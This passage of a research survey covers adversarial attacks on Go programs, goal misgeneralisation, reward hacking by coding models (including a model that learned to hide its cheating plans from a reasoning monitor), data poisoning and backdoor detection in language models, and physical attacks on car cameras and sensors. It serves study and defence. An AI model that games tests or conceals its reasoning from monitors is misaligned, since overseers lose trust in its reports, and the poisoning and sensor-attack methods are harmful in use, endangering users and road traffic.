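In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, but that seems to have taken place earlier, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the research problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for anyone to list.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes the new network as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this is evidence about ordinary play. A transformer alone didn't stop the attack in 2024, and testing whether the new network does would require training a new adversary against it.

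강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how he won the second game by settling large areas early and protecting his lead. He was playing good Go without using an exploit, so the match did not test the weakness. Shin needed two extra stones to win this way, whereas the researcher who used the cyclic attack won while giving away nine.

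In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", as 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports. His description fits the adversarial strategies. He also made the untested claim that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo, which beat him in 2017, if he had known of the weakness then.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

KataGo fails at its trained goal of winning. An agent can also become good at something other than what its trainers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for touching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

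"Get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" therefore earned exactly the same reward. To find out which the agent had learned, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over pits and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, and distinguish it from the more familiar case where the agent becomes incompetent.

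"Goal" here means only the outcome that the agent's behaviour tends towards when conditions vary. No amount of testing on the original levels could have revealed it. Counting coins is also a poor measure on the new levels, because an agent heading for the end will collect some that are in its path by chance. The levels where it reaches the end without the coin are more informative.

Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. This is encouraging, but the method depends on knowing which two goals to separate. That is obvious with a coin and a wall, but a great many goals could fit the rewards when an agent trains on millions of varied tasks.

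The robot model OpenVLA-OFT failed in a similar way when it carried on with its old task after Xie and Alanwar changed the instruction.

### A high score without the task

The reward in CoinRun was right, because the agent earned it only by getting the coin, but often the reward is wrong. Developers commonly train coding agents by running automatic tests on the agents' programs and rewarding a pass, though they want programs that work. An agent that passes the tests without solving the problem earns the same reward, so training strengthens this behavior, which researchers call reward hacking.

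*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat during training. The model discovered that it could make the test program exit early with a signal that meant success, and it used this trick across many tasks. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught most such cases, because the first model often stated its plan openly. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to leave the plan out and carried on cheating.

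Finished models do the same in tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was asked to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found only 8 cases in 1,087 attempts. A likely reason is that the research tasks let the model see the scoring code. The rate therefore depends heavily on what the agent can see and change, so neither figure applies to coding agents in general.

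Counting such cases normally means reading what the agent did, and a reader can miss a subtle trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An honest solution must fail, so every pass is a violation. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks. The researchers had told the models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, though an agent might occasionally assume that the test was right and the instructions were out of date. Hiding the tests from the agent brought the rate close to zero, but also removed feedback that an honest agent could use.

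### Telling the three failures apart

From outside, all three can look like a capable system doing something absurd. The score is often the quickest way to tell them apart.

| Failure | Cause | Score when it happens | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat by an adversarial policy | Training included too few opponents of this kind | Low | Train an opponent against a frozen copy |
| Wrong goal | Two goals earned the same reward in training | Low, once the two goals separate | Change the conditions so that the goals conflict |
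| Mistaken reward | The reward pays for something other than the task | High | Check the work by a measure the agent can't influence |

A developer who watches only the score will eventually notice a weakness to hostile opponents or a wrongly learned goal, if the right opponent or conditions turn up. But when the reward itself is mistaken, the score rises as the problem gets worse.

A remedy for one of these failures doesn't fix the others either. A more varied set of opponents would not have stopped o3 from taking the scorer's answer, and a more accurate reward could not have helped the CoinRun agent. The same CoinRun reward taught the agent to seek the coin once some of the coins had been moved, so the reward was not mistaken, even though in practice the agent had earned it by reaching the end of the level. More tasks with the same faulty tests would only have given the coding agents more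 practice at passing those tests.

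## Finding hidden faults planted in training

Nobody planted KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped groups, so nobody knew beforehand what a search for its weaknesses should find. If such a search finds nothing, the system may be sound or the search may be poor. Researchers can test how well a search works by planting faults themselves. One team trains a set of models, hides a fault in some of them and records which ones. Another team examines the models without seeing that record. Comparing the second team's findings with the record shows how many faults it missed and how many sound models it wrongly flagged as faulty.

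The results apply only to the kinds of fault the first team thought to plant, and a real attacker may plant a different kind.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's training data. This involves adding examples that pair a trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this pairing alongside its ordinary task. Someone with access to a finished model can also plant a backdoor by editing its weights.

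Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

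The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

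They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on about 20 times as much clean text.

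The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has had only its first training, but an attacker could use it for little besides disruption. The study shows that an attacker needs little poisoned text. However, the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns such a model into a safe assistant, so the backdoor might not work in a finished product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

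### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors (trojans) in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks that screen PDF files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

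In most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set with its answers and kept the test and holdout sets secret. The holdout set showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Teams submitted programs, which the standards institute NIST ran on its own machines without a network connection, so nobody could inspect a test model by hand. Later rounds published fewer examples, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned model.

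The teams' detectors estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan. The programme first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. A detector that always gives 50% scores 0.69, while a single wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores a much worse 4.6. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, so the programme switched its main measure to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one.

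### Statistics on the weights

Weight analysis is fast because it doesn't run the suspect model at all:

1. Collect models known to be clean or trojaned, preferably of the same design as the suspect.
2. For each layer, calculate summary numbers such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell clean from trojaned models by these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect and classify it.

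A backdoor can leave a trace in a model's weights because the model must assign almost any input to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own row of weights. One team found that the weights in the row for the attacker's class tend to add up to an unusually large total, since a much wider range of evidence has to count toward that class than toward the others.

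Comparing individual weights is harder, because the units in a layer can be in any order without changing what the network does. The same position can therefore mean different things in two separately trained networks. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for a group of networks that all started from pre-trained weights, where the positions still carried information.

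Backdoors tended to be harder to detect in larger models. A backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny changes, especially if the network's ordinary task is simple and leaves much of its capacity unused.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model. For an image classifier, the detector takes some clean pictures and picks a class the attacker might have targeted. It adds the same patch to every picture and adjusts the patch's pixels by gradient descent, with a penalty for large patches, until the model assigns every picture to that class. It repeats this for the other classes. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have a backdoor.

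The search is slow when there are many possibilities. In one object-detection round, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was 10 minutes. The team from Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising candidates.

Text needs a different search because a program can't change a word slightly, the way it can change a pixel. Purdue's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

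The same team's BAIT, designed for large language models, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also tends to complete that sentence when given its first word without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to one continuation across many different prompts. The method suits backdoors with a fixed response, but a backdoor that made a model write insecure code would have no single sentence to find.

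### Detection results

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in eight rounds. The last column includes some methods that look for a trigger's effects without reconstructing it.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
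| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | 0.97 | not listed |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show that analyzing weights depends heavily on having similar models to learn from. The first round used one dataset and two designs, while the second used several datasets and more designs. The perfect score for large language models comes from a test set of only 12.

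These scores don't show how useful an alarm would be where trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI's mix of half trojaned and half clean models, 90% of the detector's alarms would be correct. If one model in 1,000 had a trojan, a scan of 100,000 models would produce 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

### Why detectors did not carry over

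Many of the detectors were themselves machine-learning systems, and they overfitted. In the image round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so the teams do not seem to have tuned their programs to the test set.

Detectors also specialised in the round they were built for. One team's detector did well on the image classifiers of December 2020 but poorly on those of August 2020 and February 2021, though another team's later detectors coped better with earlier rounds. Combining detectors helped. For the December 2020 models, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, while combinations of a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average.

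Adapting detection from images to language was harder still. An image classifier has a short list of classes that an attacker could have chosen, and a detector can calculate how changes to each pixel affect the output. BERT, an early language model, has 30,522 tokens, which allow about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers. The attacker may also want to produce a tone or a topic instead of a label. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TABDet, a detector that works across three language tasks using only the model's final outputs, but all three tasks have restricted answers.

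Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect score, which seems at odds with this, came from a round that used fixed trigger phrases that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. In the earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The result for large language models is a serious limitation because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

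### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a fault that nobody planted but that an attacker can use like a backdoor. It often comes from a shortcut the model has learned. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial-image classifier that associates sports fields with schools. An army could then disguise a base as a school by laying out a football pitch.

Such faults may explain some of the detectors' false alarms. In nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models each triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models had typically undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, but many similar models did not trigger such widespread false alarms.

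To compare natural with planted faults, the testers searched for damaging patches on both clean and trojaned street-sign classifiers. On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Otherwise, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. But the testers had deliberately made their triggers reliable. If an attacker accepted a 70% success rate, this comparison couldn't distinguish the planted fault from a natural one.

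Purdue's Ex-Ray separates planted triggers from natural ones by the features they change, not by their strength. It first finds which internal features distinguish two classes, say cats and dogs, in ordinary pictures. If a suspected trigger makes the model label cats as dogs by changing much the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. A trigger that works through other features is more likely to be planted. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

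Planted behaviour in a language model may also use the same parts as ordinary behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch language when the input contains a trigger planted during initial training. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. By their overlap scores, three to six heads were on both lists. A detector that looks for a separate mechanism could easily miss such a backdoor.

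A trigger-like fault is weak evidence of sabotage. Proving sabotage would take other evidence, such as records of where the data came from and who handled the model. The fault still matters to someone deciding whether to use the model, because an attacker can exploit it whatever its origin.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because of one fault is wasteful, so TrojAI's last rounds tested removal. The measure, called fidelity, multiplies the reduction in the attack's success by the share of ordinary accuracy that remains:

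fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ · C₁/C₀

A is the attack's success rate and C is the ordinary accuracy. 0 marks their values before the repair, and 1 marks their values after it. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Some methods reject or clean suspicious inputs, and others change the model. Selective Amnesia, for example, retrains the model on randomly labelled clean data until it loses both its ordinary skill and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on correctly labelled data, which restores the ordinary skill but should not restore the backdoor, because these data don't contain the trigger.

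A method that corrected an image classifier's internal activity as it processed each picture achieved a fidelity above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights. The method was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them trojaned, which is far more than most defenders would have.

Results on language models were much worse. The best entry shown had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Even 0.52 overstates how well the entry did, because the formula counts the attack as fully removed in models that never had a trojan. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry cut the attack's success rate to 40.5%, but the models' average score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

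Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues cite the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of hidden behaviour an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tested make an attack less likely to succeed, but some of the behaviour may remain.

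### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no test, however good, can find in a practical amount of computing time.

Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, finding an input on which the original and altered models differ would require forging a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, no feasible amount of querying will find the backdoor. The proof covers only inspectors who send inputs and read outputs. Someone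 who examined the model's internals might notice the added check.

The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. But the proof covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, so it does not extend to ordinary deep networks, which also learn their own features.

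The theorem rules out a detector that works on every possible model, but TrojAI's backdoors mostly came from poisoned data, and many left traces that detectors could find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title. The theorem doesn't cover removal, and Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that removal could be practical even where perfect detection is not.

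### Detection in 2026

Newer work on language models has made progress, mostly under favourable conditions. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) treats detection as a search for the phrase that makes a model's output most malicious, so the defender must know what kind of harm to look for. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises existing detectors for assuming narrow kinds of trigger and relying on searches that require a lot of computation.

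A defender can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.987 to 0.992 for detecting inputs with a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that read the model's internal activity performed worse when the trigger depended on context. The paper's own method, which does not rely on that activity, achieved perfect detection on a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods.

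*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also analyzes weights, but its method doesn't need a collection of known trojaned models. The method scans a fine-tuned model's weights and identifies the token most likely to be part of a trigger. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When an attacker knew which weights it scans, it found none of 16 backdoors, at least eight of which still worked every time. In another eight, the trigger ranked first at one place in the weights, but stronger false signals elsewhere hid it from the overall score. A better way of combining the signals might find these triggers until attackers adapt to it too.

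## Trials on cameras, cars and other physical systems

Poisoned training data and altered pictures reach a model as files, so an attacker can set every value exactly. An attacker who wants to mislead a car usually controls only part of the scene in front of it. The camera records that part from a changing distance and angle, in uncontrolled light, and adds blur and noise. Even if the model gets one frame wrong, the full system may combine many frames or several sensors before it acts.

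### Optimising over many views

Gradient attacks on digital pictures find a change that works for one exact set of pixels. For a printed pattern, researchers instead look for one that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise over δ the average over t of L(f(t(x, δ)), y)

Here δ is the pattern, x is the object that carries it, and t is a view with a random distance, angle and lighting. The program renders the object in a batch of views, calculates for each one how the pattern should change to raise the loss L, and applies the average of those changes. A pattern that always works from one position and never from 99 others has an average success rate of 1%, so the search would select one that works 60% of the time from any position instead. *PHANTOM* (2025) credits this method, Expectation Over Transformations, with laying the foundation for physical attacks.

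The results depend on how realistic the simulated views are. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) designed a car camouflage in the driving simulator CARLA and tested it on a 1:18 scale car. It succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three families of models, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. A pattern meant to fool a two-lens camera also has to work in both pictures at once. *Cheating Stereo Matching* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) therefore covered a whole car with texture and rendered it as each lens would record it.

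### From stop signs to depth sensors

Most early trials used road signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) begins its history in 2017, with posters that covered a whole sign. By 2019, researchers had used stickers to hide real stop signs from research models, and had made models detect signs that weren't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial car's sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs.

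Researchers then turned to sensors that measure distance. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone two lights at a stereo camera, which has two lenses. The software matched one light in the left picture with the other light in the right picture and reported a nearby obstacle that didn't exist.

### How stripes mislead a stereo camera

Stereo cameras are popular because they are cheap. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts a camera module at $30 to $80, roughly 10 to 100 times less than lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An object close to the camera appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly moves. If d is the difference in pixels, the distance is

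Z = f · B / d

where B is the gap between the lenses and f is their focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, a difference of 12 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

To measure d, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. It compares a small patch of the left picture with patches along the same row of the right picture and picks the best match. A repeating pattern has several good matches. If it repeats every s pixels, the matching cost C at a point x satisfies

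C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains. If the pattern in the example repeats every 4 pixels, the correct difference of 12 pixels competes with 8 pixels, which would put the object at 15 metres, and with 16 pixels, which would put it at 7.5 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to two steps before the matching. Each half of the camera samples the scene on a grid of pixels, and calibration then aligns the two pictures. Stripes rarely fall on the grid the same way in both pictures, and the small differences can make a wrong match look better than the right one. An attacker can therefore control the measured distance quite finely by choosing the pattern, without using machine learning.

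Two of the affected programs, BM and SGBM, are conventional matching algorithms that don't learn from data, so learning cannot be the only cause of the fault. Three neural networks had a similar weakness. A network could in principle use the rest of the car to find the right match, but training on ordinary scenes evidently hadn't taught these networks to do so reliably.

The researchers also tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The pattern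 doesn't have to cover the whole scene. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

The evidence about the cameras is strong because the researchers measured the error on real products. The evidence about cars is weaker. The road test took place at a controlled facility, and the evidence that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h comes only from the CARLA simulator. The braking result also concerns obstacles that seem closer than they are. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could be more dangerous, because a car might brake too late.

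Earlier work on repeating patterns had mixed results. In *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch barely worked. The patch was 7 metres away and was measured as 7.1 metres away, so the researchers then optimised the gaps between the repeats. But *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists repeated blocks among the three most effective features of a patch. The patterns in *Illusion of Depth* may work better because the researchers took the camera's sampling and calibration into account.

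Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences did not stop the attack. Their own defence uses the similarity scores that the software already computes for possible matches. An ordinary surface usually has one clear best match, while stripes have several with nearly equal scores, so the scores can show when a distance is unreliable. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to detect repetition and stop the program from choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, they modified the models. They tested the defence in simulation and on a real vehicle, but it still needs testing against adaptive attacks.

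### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps cars and drones detect people at night or in fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three flaws in how these cameras produce a picture, and triggered all three with a cheap heat lamp whose radiation is invisible to people.

The first flaw affects contrast. The camera has to convert thousands of heat levels into 256 shades. It normally boosts the contrast of faint details, but in scenes with very varied temperatures it can end up simply stretching the range:

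shade = 0.83 · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here, I is the reading at one point, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the picture, and 0.83 is the value that fitted one of the cameras. Suppose the readings run from 6,000 to 7,500 and a pedestrian's is 7,250, which gives a shade of 176. If a lamp raises the highest reading to 16,000, the pedestrian's shade drops to 26 and the pedestrian fades from view.

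The second flaw is in calibration. Every few minutes, the camera updates a correction for each pixel. If something hot is in view during an update, the correction leaves a silhouette of it in pictures until the next update. The third flaw is a reflection inside the lens, which puts a ghost image of the heat source on the opposite side of the picture. Unlike the flares in ordinary cameras, the ghost keeps the source's shape, so a person-shaped source produces a person-shaped ghost.

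The researchers drove a car at 40 km/h with three thermal cameras and ran three standard object detectors on the images. The ranges and minimums in the table cover all three detectors.

| Camera | Pedestrian missed (contrast flaw) | False pedestrian detected (calibration flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | at least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | at least 83.6% |

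Real cameras have these flaws, but the attacks might be harder on the road than in these tests. To create false pedestrians, the researchers had to hold the lamp within about 3 metres of the camera around the time it recalibrated. In a night-time test, they set the Boson's contrast limit to imitate a scene that triggers the first flaw. Such scenes do occur naturally. At a common setting, 19% to 61% of the pictures in three public datasets met the condition. The ghost images worked less well in motion, fooling the three detectors 24% to 76% of the time at 2.5 km/h. The detectors were research models that the team had adapted to thermal pictures, and the team did not test how a complete driving system would react to the errors.

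The proposed defences change the camera's processing, for example so that it ignores sudden spikes in heat when it sets the contrast. With that change, one detector found a pedestrian beside the lamp in at least 96% of pictures. Fixing the camera makes sense because the data are already wrong when the car or drone receives them, as Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026).

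### A wrapped Toyota

The evidence for a car wrap reported in August 2026 is much weaker. Its designer, the security researcher Bill Swearingen, ran about 31 million computer tests to find a pattern that keeps software from recognising a car. At the Def Con hacking conference, he then had a wrapped Toyota Yaris driven past a Flock licence-plate camera. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently didn't classify it as a car. This was a single test, and the claim came from Swearingen himself.

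The video channel Donut Media got less favourable results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera still detected the Yaris when only its body was wrapped, and that the pattern sometimes seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. Nobody reported a test with a plain wrap over the windows, so covering them may have mattered more than the pattern.

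Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for one pattern that beats many models at once. A software update could also defeat a pattern that works today, as Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) says of clothing. The article warns people not to rely on such clothing without serious testing.

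### Why attacks work less well on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how well published attacks on traffic-sign recognition work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands and drove them at 5 mph towards stop signs and speed-limit signs covered with adversarial stickers. The stickers came from three attacks, which the researchers rebuilt because the original code was not public. They built each attack using two research models and tried it three times on every sign that a car could read.

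The attacks never hid the sign in 28 of the 30 combinations and hid it every time in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. In those two cases the attacks did better than they had against research models, so a commercial system isn't always harder to fool.

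One possible reason for the low success rate is that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. If the approach has m stretches and the attack works on each with probability p, then

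chance of hiding a sign = pᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign is only 33% when p = 0.8, but the chance of creating a false sign is 67% even when p = 0.2.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success of the three attacks against the models they were designed for.

| Attack | Average over all distances | Estimate for a car with memory |
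|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack on road signs worked almost every time from beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A high average success rate can therefore hide a short stretch where the car recognises the sign.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks defeated had it. Differences between the research models and the commercial ones probably explain many of the failed attacks. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but an attack that works at 20 metres may well work at 15. Memory also makes false signs easier to create. For SIB, the researchers estimated success rates of 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hidden ones when the attack had to transfer to other models. They did not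 test false signs on the four cars.

Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of objects to go undetected but had no effect on the full system, which also tracked objects and planned the car's movements. But it also cites work in which patches on the road made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. A high success rate against a model is therefore a poor estimate of what the vehicle will do, though it is a reason to test the whole vehicle.

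### Does combining sensors help?

Combining sensors should help because different sensors fail in different ways. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that attacks on cameras mostly change what an object seems to be, while attacks on lidar change its shape or position and attacks on radar change its motion. A system could look for contradictions between the sensors' readings.

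The benefit of a second sensor depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two sensors 20% of the time, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can hide an obstacle 4% of the time but create a false one 36% of the time. If both sensors must agree, the two figures swap. Neither rule protects against both kinds of error, and the 4% figure no longer holds if an attack affects both sensors at once, because it assumes they are fooled independently.

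The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects evaded every tested detector that combined a camera with lidar. In 2022, other researchers sent false signals to the lidar alone and defeated all eight algorithms they tried, including some that also used a camera. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), Khan and Hasan added matching false objects to camera and lidar data and fooled a leading model in 85.5% of 400 scenes. They edited the data without building any attack hardware, so their result shows that matching false signals can fool the model, but not how hard it would be to align those signals on a road.

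A second sensor of the same kind gives less protection. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched only one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The camera then measured a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away.

The thermal study gives some of the clearest evidence both for and against combining sensors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked two models that use thermal and ordinary pictures together, altering only the thermal ones. The silhouettes left by calibration caused false detections at most 56% and 70% of the time, compared with up to 94% for models that used thermal pictures alone. Ghost images still succeeded up to 98% and 91% of the time. Both models' pedestrian detection scores started at 0.94 or higher out of 1, and the contrast flaw lowered one by 0.80 and the other by 0.31. The researchers think one model gave the thermal picture priority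 because its design assumes that the ordinary camera is the one that fails in poor light.

Adding a sensor therefore helps only if the software can identify which sensor is unreliable. *SoK* finds that papers revealing an attack on one sensor commonly propose combining sensors as a defence without testing whether it works.

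## Official measurements of face recognition

The road trials covered a few cars and a few dozen signs. Official tests of face recognition are much larger, because governments buy the technology and hold millions of photographs to test it on.

### From photograph to match

A face-recognition network converts a photograph into a list of numbers called a template. Training pulls templates of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare templates a and b, many systems calculate

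s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

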